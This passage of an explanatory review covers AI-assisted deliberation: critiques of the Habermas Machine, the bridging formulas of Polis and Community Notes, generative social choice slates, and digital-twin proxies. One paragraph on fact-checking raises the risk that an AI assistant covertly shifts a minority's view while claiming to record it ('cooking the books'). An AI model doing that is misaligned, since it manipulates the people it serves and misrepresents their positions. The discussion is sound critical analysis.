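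A statement can be more informative than a human mediator's and still avoid the point in dispute. A direct test would be to ask participants, after they approve a statement, what they think it commits the group to. If Ruth says it means votes at 16 next year and Joan says it means a review, they have agreed only on the wording, a problem that approval ratings can't detect.

### Whether agreement is the right aim

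Some political theorists object to the machine's purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design forces agreement. The procedure always returns a winning statement, so a group cannot conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable. He adds that a good political process leaves its results open to challenge, while the machine presents the final statement as settled.

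In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) call the Habermas Machine's procedure "deliberation without citizens". Participants never defend a view to someone who rejects it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that when participants change position, they do so because an algorithm has calculated what they will accept, not because of an argument between equals.

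The experiments partly support this. A procedure built around a mediator's statement raised agreement, but reading other people's reasons did not. If winning statements by human mediators had a similar effect, though, the algorithm can't be the whole cause. The criticism would then apply to any mediator who meets the parties separately and proposes terms, and few people think labour or divorce mediation is illegitimate. Politics differs in that a group statement may bind or influence people who had no part in it.

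The dispute is partly over the name, because both critical articles argue that Tessler and colleagues misread Habermas. On the critics' account, he thought people must be open to agreement when they argue, because otherwise they are only trying to get their own way. He did not think a discussion has to end in agreement, and in 2022 he described consensus as "unattainable".

Habermas also objected, according to a blog post, *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). He told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for future projects or services. The machine could still be a good mediator despite its name, but Habermas's theory can't be used to justify it.

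In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues defend a looser aim. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe them deeply. A statement could set the agenda for a group's next meeting by recording that the group agrees on civics lessons and disagrees on the voting age. They also stress that the statements are proposals that people are free to reject.

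This answers the objection that the machine can only manufacture consensus. Nothing in the procedure prevents a draft from describing a disagreement, and the participants' ratings would show if they all disliked the winning draft. It defends the experiments less convincingly, because they measured success by higher approval and less division. By that measure, a group that understood its disagreement better but remained just as divided would have made no progress.

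Palomo Hernández also objects to how the experiments set the agenda. The researchers removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies, and the examples they gave the language model shaped the rest. Those examples ranged from horoscopes to whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, a wording that could imply such taxes had already gone up a lot. A model that generates questions from past controversies will also tend to miss assumptions that everyone shares but perhaps shouldn't. He concedes that the questions are not part of the machine and that participants could bring their own. The objection therefore limits how far the results apply to subjects that people choose for themselves.

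His complaint about fairness is weaker. He describes the machine as adding up predicted agreement, which fits its 2022 predecessor but not the 2024 version. But he is right that both versions take people's preferences as given, so someone who thinks deliberation exists to improve preferences will find both inadequate.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe is more sympathetic and accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but he doubts whether a consensus generator produces agreement in the relevant sense. He also raises concerns about moral inclusion and the kind of rationality built into the system.

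Oleart and Palomo Hernández criticize small citizen panels in general, with or without AI. They think democracy needs parties, trade unions and social movements that can exert power, and that panels of isolated citizens distract from building them. They also distrust a tool for democratic agreement that comes from one of the world's largest companies. No experiment on group statements could settle whether they are right, because someone could accept every figure in the *Science* paper and still prefer a strong union to a good mediator.

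### What people lose by never meeting

Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, thinks this leaves out most of what makes deliberation valuable. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, he argues that people come to understand one another's values through friction, including irritation and open disagreement. The experiments measured approval and agreement, but not whether participants came to trust or respect people on the other side. Without that trust or respect, he says, a shared statement may be only a compromise in language.

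Tessler and colleagues have some evidence in reply, from surveys taken after the discussions. Participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and about the issue itself. They usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to take a particular view. But someone can learn that Joan distrusts teenagers' judgement without respecting Joan, and a general question about learning doesn't show how participants felt about one another.

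Separating people also has advantages. Someone writing privately to a machine does not have to worry about looking foolish or offending a neighbour, so they may be franker. No one can dominate by talking the longest. When some people in a dispute are afraid of others, private submissions may be the only way to get honest opinions.

Which of these matters more depends on what happens after the statement. Mutual trust has little further use for five strangers who advise a minister and go home, but five neighbours who agree on a plan for a shared garden will have to carry it out together, and a text they all approve won't help much if they still suspect one another. Tessler and colleagues say that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust one another.

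They also point out that face-to-face meetings can disadvantage people who are not in the room. A decision can affect far more people than a meeting can hold, so a less thorough process that includes thousands of them might be fairer than a more thorough one that includes 40. The experiments have not yet shown that the Habermas Machine can work at that scale, because their groups had at most five members.

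According to The GovLab, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" at the talk in Boston and favoured hybrids that keep some direct conversation. Software can already moderate that conversation. Gelauff and colleagues reported in 2023 that people on a Stanford platform rated video discussions with an automated moderator as highly as discussions with a human one. The Habermas Machine could draft a statement after a discussion like that, and an experiment could then compare groups that had talked with groups that had not. This would be the most useful next test, because it would measure what groups lose when their members don't talk to each other directly.

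Participants saw the machine's statements as less biased than the human ones. Sætra also worries that if people come to think of software as neutral, they may examine its drafts less carefully than they would a neighbour's. He suggests testing whether people judge the same statement differently when they believe a machine wrote it.

### Facts and unequal stakes

The machine's designers deliberately set aside the quality of what people say and concentrated on combining their opinions fairly. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that most European countries let 16-year-olds vote in national elections, the machine could put that claim into the group statement, and a majority would approve. Some accounts overstate what the machine does. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, for example, describes it as assessing arguments and identifying fallacies.

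Tessler and colleagues suggest several ways to add fact-checking. An AI system could answer participants' questions before they write, using material that experts have already vetted. It could help them put their opinions into words, which might also reduce the advantage of people who write well. Or participants could attach notes to doubtful claims, as in Community Notes on the social network X, and the machine could help identify which notes had support from both sides.

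All of these options give the system more influence over people's opinions before it combines them. An assistant that corrects Dev's mistake about Europe is useful, but if it also tells Joan her worry about parents is unfounded, it may be changing the minority's view instead of recording it. Joan can't easily tell which it is doing. Tessler and colleagues call this danger "cooking the books". Vetted material with named authors seems the safest of their options, since people on both sides can inspect it before the discussion starts.

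Better information would not settle how much each person's view should count. The machine gives every participant an equal vote. Spang and Coeckelbergh object to this in a letter titled *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. A 16-year-old has more to gain or lose from the voting age than Joan does. The problem is worse on asylum, because a sample that reflects the UK population will contain very few asylum seekers. The machine could easily give some rankings more weight, but it is hard to decide who has more at stake, and the participants would probably disagree about that too.

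## How bridging methods find statements that opposed groups accept

*Bridging* means favouring statements that are accepted by groups that usually disagree, rather than statements with the most total support. The Habermas Machine gives each participant an equal vote, whereas bridging can give a small group's agreement as much weight as a large group's. Two systems apply bridging to thousands or millions of people. Polis maps opinion in public consultations, and Community Notes determines which corrections appear under posts on the social network X.

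### How Polis maps opinion

A Polis conversation starts with an open question, such as what should change in a town. The convener, who runs the conversation, usually adds some seed statements so the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it hard to take the conversation off topic.

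Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software then does with the votes:

1. It builds a vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It drops people who cast fewer than seven votes and fills the remaining gaps. If Ruth never saw a statement, her entry is the average of the votes that other people cast on it.
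3. It reduces each row to two numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. The result is a map on which people who vote alike sit close together.
4. It divides the map into groups with K-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several centres and shifts the centres until they settle. The software tries two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated clusters.
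5. It scores every statement by how much each group agrees with it.

Step 2 creates a problem for step 3 because someone who voted on only a few statements has a row of mostly averages, which places them near the middle of the map whatever they think. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore moves to twice their original distance from the centre. The designers call this correction somewhat ad hoc.

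Polis never analyses the words in a statement, so it works equally well in Traditional Chinese and in English. But it has no access to anyone's reasons, which Tessler and colleagues see as the main weakness of such platforms compared with a mediator that works from whole paragraphs.

### The bridging score

For each group $g$ and statement $c$, Polis estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

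$$P_g(c) = \frac{1 + A_g(c)}{2 + N_g(c)} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(c) = \prod_g P_g(c)$$

$A_g(c)$ is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement, and $N_g(c)$ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 smooth the estimate so that a single vote cannot make it 0% or 100%.

Suppose a conversation has one group of 100 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

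| | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Total support | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 | 10 | 75% | 81/102 × 11/22 = 0.40 |
| Statement 2 | 65 | 14 | 66% | 66/102 × 15/22 = 0.44 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but statement 2 has the higher bridging score because the small group likes it better. One extra supporter adds 1/22 to the small group's estimate but only 1/102 to the large group's, so each member of the small group affects their own group's estimate over four times as much as a member of the large group affects theirs. Small and colleagues intend this to protect against the tyranny of the majority.

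A statement can still score well when most of one group doesn't support it. Before smoothing, a statement with 95% agreement in one group and 45% in the other scores 0.43, slightly more than the 0.42 for a statement with 65% in both. A stricter rule would score each statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group. Smoothing also gives a group a rate of 50% if nobody in it has voted on a statement, which is higher than the 41% it would get if eight of its 20 members had agreed. A convener should therefore check how many votes a high score is based on.

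Bridging does not seem to reward vague wording, though critics have raised that worry about the Habermas Machine. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tests this on Polis data, using the stricter lowest-rate score, and on collective statements from groups that began with both supporters and opponents of a proposal. Highly ambiguous statements did not win over the opponents and made the supporters less enthusiastic. Concrete proposals that both sides could accept seem to do better.

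### How Community Notes separates helpfulness from partisanship

On X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The method builds on Polis. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which Meta uses instead of outside fact-checkers.

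X makes its algorithm and data public. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the basic model, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be, and $i_n$ is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The last term, the product of $f_u$ and $f_n$, accounts for partisanship. These are the positions of the rater and the note on the same line. The product raises the predicted rating when both positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software works out the positions from the pattern of ratings, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right.

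Fitting the model means choosing the numbers that best reproduce the real ratings, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on the positions, so fitting attributes praise to shared politics where possible. A note gets a high $i_n$ only if people on both sides praise it.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, 90 raters are at +1 and 10 are at −1, and all have average generosity.

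| | $i_n$ | $f_n$ | Predicted rating, 90 raters | Predicted rating, 10 raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Bridging note | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The partisan note has the higher average, but only the bridging note can appear in public. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes that score in between need more ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos list further checks that the live system applies. For example, the note's position must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note needs a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X also runs extra models for particular topics and groups of users.

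Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found that X had published only 10.85% of the notes. The rate was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, where people on both sides recognise the harm, but 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

### Slates of statements

Polis and Community Notes can only pick from texts that people have submitted. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new ones. Their method produces a *slate*, a short list of statements, instead of a single winner. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, and the statements may contradict one another.

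With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate and sets aside the 20 people who like it most. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement. The language model writes candidate statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. The Habermas Machine's simulated election uses the same two abilities to find one text for everybody.

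Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate has a property they call *balanced justified representation*. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ the rating that person $i$ would give statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement on the slate that represents person $i$. Each statement represents $n/k$ people, give or take rounding. The slate has the property if there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating level $\theta$ for which

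$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad \text{and} \quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

In the example, if any 20 people would all call the same statement excellent, the slate must give at least one of them a statement they call excellent. This applies to every statement anyone could write, not only those the model came up with. But it is weaker than it may sound, because the other 19 may all get something less than excellent.

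The proof assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts every rating perfectly. To see how far GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell short, Fish and colleagues had 100 US residents answer open questions about abortion and rate how well five example statements captured their views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers then hid one rating at a time, and GPT-4o predicted it from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, it ranked them correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was worse at identifying which participants could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering method for that task.

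The researchers then showed the finished slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement so that overall ratings were as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well". Three of the statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

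For comparison, GPT-4o also read everyone's answers and wrote five statements at once, without the procedure. That slate scored 78 out of 100. The procedure's lead of six people is slim, which suggests that much of its success came from having five statements to choose from and a capable model to write them. However, the procedure left fewer people with grounds for complaint. For each slate, the researchers looked for people who all thought highly of the same statement on the other slate and had all received a worse one. They found at most five such people for their own slate and nine for the simpler one, both well short of the 20 that would break the guarantee.

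Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If every predicted rating is within $\beta$ levels of the truth, and the statements the model writes always win at least a share $\gamma$ of the best achievable support, then the smallest group the guarantee covers is $1/\gamma$ times as large as before, and the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to $2\beta$ levels. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, a group needs 25 people instead of 20, and the guarantee is only that at least one of them has a statement within two levels of the one they could all have had.

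They also proved that no method can improve on the $2\beta$ shortfall. But $\beta$ has to cover the worst prediction error, and an average error of 0.93 is a poor guide to that. If a single prediction on the seven-point scale could be three levels out, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of six levels, which is the full range of the scale. Slates did much better than the worst case in simulations with random errors, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. Still, nobody should cite the guarantee for a real slate without knowing how large the worst prediction errors are.

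The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. A designer can ask for a slate of 160 words, for example. A group's share of the words depends on its size, so a view that nine people hold gets more space than a view that one person holds.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher than four simpler methods on every dataset, but the scores were GPT-4o's estimates of what each person would have thought of the slate. These estimates correlated only weakly with PROSE's own predictions of the same people's preferences, which it had obtained from GPT-4o by a different method, so at least one set must have been rather inaccurate. The 2023 method therefore still has better evidence from people.

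### One statement or several

For the five residents discussing the voting age, a slate of two would contain draft A (lower it to 16 in all elections) to represent Ruth, Dev and Callum, and draft C (keep it at 18) for Joan and Marek. Draft B, the compromise that won the vote, would drop out, since only Callum ranks it first.

A council that wants to know what residents think would learn more from the slate, since B alone doesn't show that four of the five would have preferred something else. But the council can't adopt A and C together. If it has to pass something that night, B is more useful, because a slate leaves the choice to whoever reads it. Bridging scores are somewhere between the two, since they identify individual points on which the groups agree but don't combine them into a policy.

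Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that would suit either format. Before a slate is adopted, participants would vote on it alongside statements they had written themselves. The slate would fail if enough people preferred one of those statements to what the slate gave them. This would catch bad predictions, but it would require more votes from participants, whose time the predictions were meant to save.

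### Filling in votes that nobody cast

Large conversations produce far more statements than anyone will read. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) examines 18 Polis datasets in which participants saw 18.2% of the statements on average, and often as many as a third of participants responded to only one statement.

Votes aren't missing at random, either. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) points out that some subgroups vote much more than others, which skews the totals, so some platforms predict the missing votes. Polis does this only crudely, filling the gaps with averages to draw the map but counting only real votes in the bridging score. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, predicts votes from both voting patterns and the statement's meaning, which it represents with text embeddings.

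Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, proposed using language models to predict votes. They ranked this among the riskier uses, much riskier than sorting statements by topic.

Evidence from ordinary surveys supports their caution. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of filling in missing answers by their coverage, which is how often their range of estimates contains the true value. Two openly available language models reached 60% and 65% without any examples, and one of them reached 88% with 100 examples. A standard statistical method reached 95%, and leaving out the people with missing answers gave 92%. Stronger models might close the gap, but a convener with a large table of votes has little reason to start with a language model.

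Fish and colleagues' error of 0.93 points came from a more favourable setting, in which participants typically spent 26 minutes answering questions and had rated four similar statements. A typical Polis user leaves only a few clicks. Language models have a clearer advantage when a statement is new, because a method based only on voting patterns has no data on it until somebody votes.

A predicted vote is a small step towards a proxy that votes for a named individual. Like Callum's proxy, it can miss a change of mind that taking part would have caused. Participants also wouldn't normally know that the software had filled in a vote for them, so they couldn't correct it.

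### Machine-written summaries

A raw Polis report is hard for a mayor to use, and turning one into readable prose takes dozens of hours of skilled work. In 2023 experiments, Small and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude sort the Bowling Green statements by topic and summarise them in batches, using the number of agree and disagree votes on each. The topics matched the team's manual analysis, but the team did not rigorously test whether the model would produce the same topics each time. They recommend that people review the results and that summaries cite specific statements so readers can check each claim against the votes.

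Few researchers have asked participants whether such summaries represent them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that put this question to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by a summary built with a social choice method than by Polis's summary. This fits the argument for slates, since a list of points everyone accepts may contain nothing a particular person cares about.

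### Three public consultations

The best-known use of Polis is the 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, part of a public process called vTaiwan. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers and the general public. Nearly 2,000 people took part and split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance and supported fair regulation. One of the most popular statements was that the government should use the challenge from Uber to improve ordinary taxis. vTaiwan was set up so that results like these would be discussed in face-to-face meetings and then turned into law, and Small and colleagues write that Polis has directly affected legislation.

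In 2018 about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green said what would make their area a better place to live. The town was divided over national politics, but people agreed on a range of local matters, including traffic, development and internet access. The organisers hoped residents would hold officials to these points. Researchers have since used the data to test PROSE and to try out language models on Polis conversations.

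During Austria's national climate assembly in 2022, by contrast, more than 5,000 people joined five Polis conversations that fed into the assembly's six weekends of meetings. This combination makes sense because assembly members could discuss the reasons that a vote on a 140-character statement leaves out.

Participation has continued to grow, and Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, reports that more than 18,000 people joined a Polis consultation in Finland in 2024. The effect on policy is harder to establish because a government that acts on a popular idea might have done so anyway. A British team that used Polis for a consultation on campaign data expected getting the results into law to be the hardest part.

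### What bridging leaves out

The Taiwanese groups agreed that regulation should be fair but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, which was much of the dispute. Wording also affected which statements people accepted. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that the taxi service could improve. Someone who read only the shared statements might think the dispute was nearly over, but Polis also publishes the divisive statements, so a careful reader can find the conflict.

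Community Notes does not give ordinary readers such a second list. If a correction fails to bridge, the post appears without it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to be published (cited in *Community Notes*, 2025). Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes alongside data on political positions in 13 countries, and they blame the design for the undermoderation. A rule that requires both sides to agree is least likely to publish notes on the subjects that divide them most. The missing notes can mislead readers, because earlier research found that people judge false headlines without warnings to be more accurate when other headlines have them.

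X's system can also miss some kinds of disagreement, because it places everyone on a single line that roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions, cut the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third added almost nothing. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note on Covid vaccines might therefore win support from both left and right but go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies reject it. Adding the second line to the model would not get such notes published, since their general helpfulness scores stay low. Someone would have to decide which divisions a note needs to bridge.

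Polis has a similar difficulty with small groups. It never reports more than five groups, and the bridging score protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the software produces two groups of 60 instead of groups of 100 and 20, and one of them contains all 20 members of the minority. If the other 100 people's votes are spread evenly, statement 1 now beats statement 2, which the minority prefers, by 0.55 to 0.43, even though nobody has changed a vote.

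The group boundaries are not very stable. Gelauff studied 119 Polis conversations and found that no one can reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes, because the software starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. He advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes, which is sound advice, especially when a report emphasizes the number of groups.

All these methods also depend on who takes part, because bridging can only balance the groups that are present. A Polis convener chooses whom to invite, writes the seed statements and can reject new ones. People who join early miss later statements unless they return, and early statements collect more votes. In the Uber consultation, moderation cut the number of statements from nearly 200 to 98, and the seven-vote minimum helped cut the number of participants to 1,238.

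On Community Notes, a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and smaller languages have too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos counted 1,921 notes in Greek, with a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 overall. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raises that rate to 11.68%, close to the average for all languages, so the shortage of raters explains most of the gap between Greek and the average.

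Organised groups can exploit this dependence. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned helpful status within about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and one other. Bridging makes such campaigns harder than a simple majority vote would, because people who always vote together end up on the same side. But a note needs support from both sides, so a campaign can block it by turning only one side against it.

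## How a proxy is built from one person's answers

A proxy has to use what its person said earlier to infer answers that person never gave. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with digital twins, because they can check a twin's answers by asking the real person the same questions.

### What a proxy can start from

The easiest starting point is a demographic profile, such as age, education, income and party. Many people have also answered surveys, which record their views on particular questions. A long interview takes more effort but lets people bring up things no questionnaire would cover. The Habermas Machine's reward model starts from a written opinion, and Habermolt's standing proxies start from a stored memory of earlier conversations.

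There are three main ways to use this material. *Prompting* means giving it to the language model along with each new question. *Retrieval* means giving the model only the passages that seem relevant to the question, which helps when the record is long. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on people's past answers.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of these inputs. An AI interviewed 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours each, covering their life stories and views on current issues. The researchers gave a language model each person's full transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and had it answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

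The twins in the study matched 68.85% of people's answers. When people answered the same questions again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The study's well-known figure of 85% is the first percentage divided by the second, though it is easy to mistake for the share of answers the twins got right.

Dividing by the retest figure makes sense because some people answer a question differently from one week to the next, and a twin can't reasonably predict that. But the result also depends on how easy the questions are to guess, as a November 2026 revision of the study shows. Park and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and left out 27 questions that were too similar to the interview's. In the table, the second column shows each result divided by the retest figure, and the third compares the result with a demographic profile.

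| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by retest | Gain over demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | −1.1 points |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% | 0 |
| Paragraph people wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | −0.7 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | +8.9 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 87% | +9.0 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | +12.4 |
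| Interview and survey answers, fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 95% | +14.8 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | +19.1 |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the measure that produced the famous 85%, so the gain over demographics is more informative than the score itself. An interview closes a little under half of the gap between a demographic profile's accuracy and the person's own consistency, and adding survey answers raises that to about two-thirds.

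The paragraph people wrote about themselves added nothing, and other writing may not help much either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests whether models can predict people's answers to personality questionnaires from texts they wrote, and finds that most predictions stay close to a generic guess. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. A paragraph about the question under discussion should be more useful, since it at least states the person's position.

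In 2024 Park and colleagues concluded that interviews predicted a person's answers better than surveys did, but in their 2026 revision the two did equally well. One likely reason is that in 2024 they withheld all of the person's survey answers in the same category as the question being predicted, while in 2026 they withheld only the answer to that question. Survey answers apparently work as well as an interview if some of them are on closely related subjects. Surveys did better on attitudes, and interviews did better on work, religion and well-being.

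The interviews contained a direct answer to only about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Much of each interview was redundant. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the match fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### How twins can match a group and miss its members

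Suppose the five residents use a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour) to rate a proposal to let 16-year-olds vote in council elections. The table compares their ratings with three invented sets of predictions. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so perfect predictions score 1. *Correlation* measures whether the people with higher predicted ratings also gave higher real ones.

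| | Ruth | Dev | Callum | Joan | Marek | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
| Average for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | None |
| Too favourable | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Swapped | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 | −0.86 |

Giving everyone the average is as accurate as the "too favourable" set, but only the "too favourable" set shows which people like the proposal more than others. High correlation isn't enough either, because the "too favourable" set contains no opponents. Joan's proxy would be neutral and Marek's would vote in favour.

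The swapped predictions have the right average and the right spread of ratings. Three of the five are in favour, as in reality, but only Callum's prediction is correct. A pollster who reports only totals could use these twins without misleading anyone. They would fail badly as proxies, because Joan's would argue in her name for votes at 16, which she opposes. The total is also right only if all five residents send proxies. If only Joan sends one, it changes the vote from three to two in favour to four to one.

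Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use the same kind of shuffling to distinguish matching the group from matching individuals. They reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of human respondents, and 35 of these checked only whether the averages matched. Six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, but none of the six reported whether its model did better than predicting the average answer for everyone.

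A model can match a population's survey results without representing any of its members. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, had a language model answer surveys as a range of invented characters, then weighted the characters until their combined answers fitted published results. The weighted answers also came close to the real results on questions the researchers had held back. This could be useful for survey research, but none of the characters corresponds to a real person, so the results don't show whether a proxy can speak for Joan.

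Correlations need care too, because researchers calculate them in two ways. In 2024 Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their twin's across all the questions. That figure can be high just because the twin gives high ratings to things most people like. For a proxy, it is more useful to calculate the correlation across people for one question at a time, as in the table above.

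### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on subjects including background, personality and economic preferences. On questions held back from that dataset, twins had reached 72% accuracy, which was 88% of people's consistency with their own answers on retest. Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part.

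Twins given the full record of past answers reached an accuracy of 0.748, and twins given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.746, a difference that is not statistically significant. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlations differed more, at 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. Hundreds of past answers therefore helped the model tell people apart slightly better but hardly brought its answers closer to people's own.

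Peng and colleagues identify five distortions behind these results:

- *Insufficient individuation.* Twins differed from one another less than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- *Stereotyping.* Their answers were closer still to those of twins that had only demographic facts.
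- *Representation bias.* Twins were less accurate for some groups of people than for others.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts, keener on regulating fees and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins tended to know the right answer to factual questions that many people got wrong, and to choose more strategically.

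Ideological bias is especially worrying for group decisions. Random errors by many proxies partly cancel out, but if every proxy's answers favor regulation slightly more than the person's own views do, the group's overall position shifts toward regulation.

More recent results are better on some of these points. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, twins given both interviews and survey answers matched their own person 73% of the time and matched a twin with no personal information 64% of the time. Twins given only demographics matched their own person 61% of the time and the twin with no personal information 75% of the time. The twins with interviews and survey answers also showed almost no partisan lean, but they were still too rational in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger. In those games, none of the prompted twins predicted people's choices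 better than the average choice did.

A newer model may explain part of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues did no better with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than with their original model, GPT-4.1. The difference in questions probably matters more. The fuller twins in the revised study were given the person's other answers from the same survey they were predicting, while those in the 19 studies had to predict responses to new material. A proxy will usually have to predict responses to new material too, because a group rarely needs to discuss a question that everyone has already answered.

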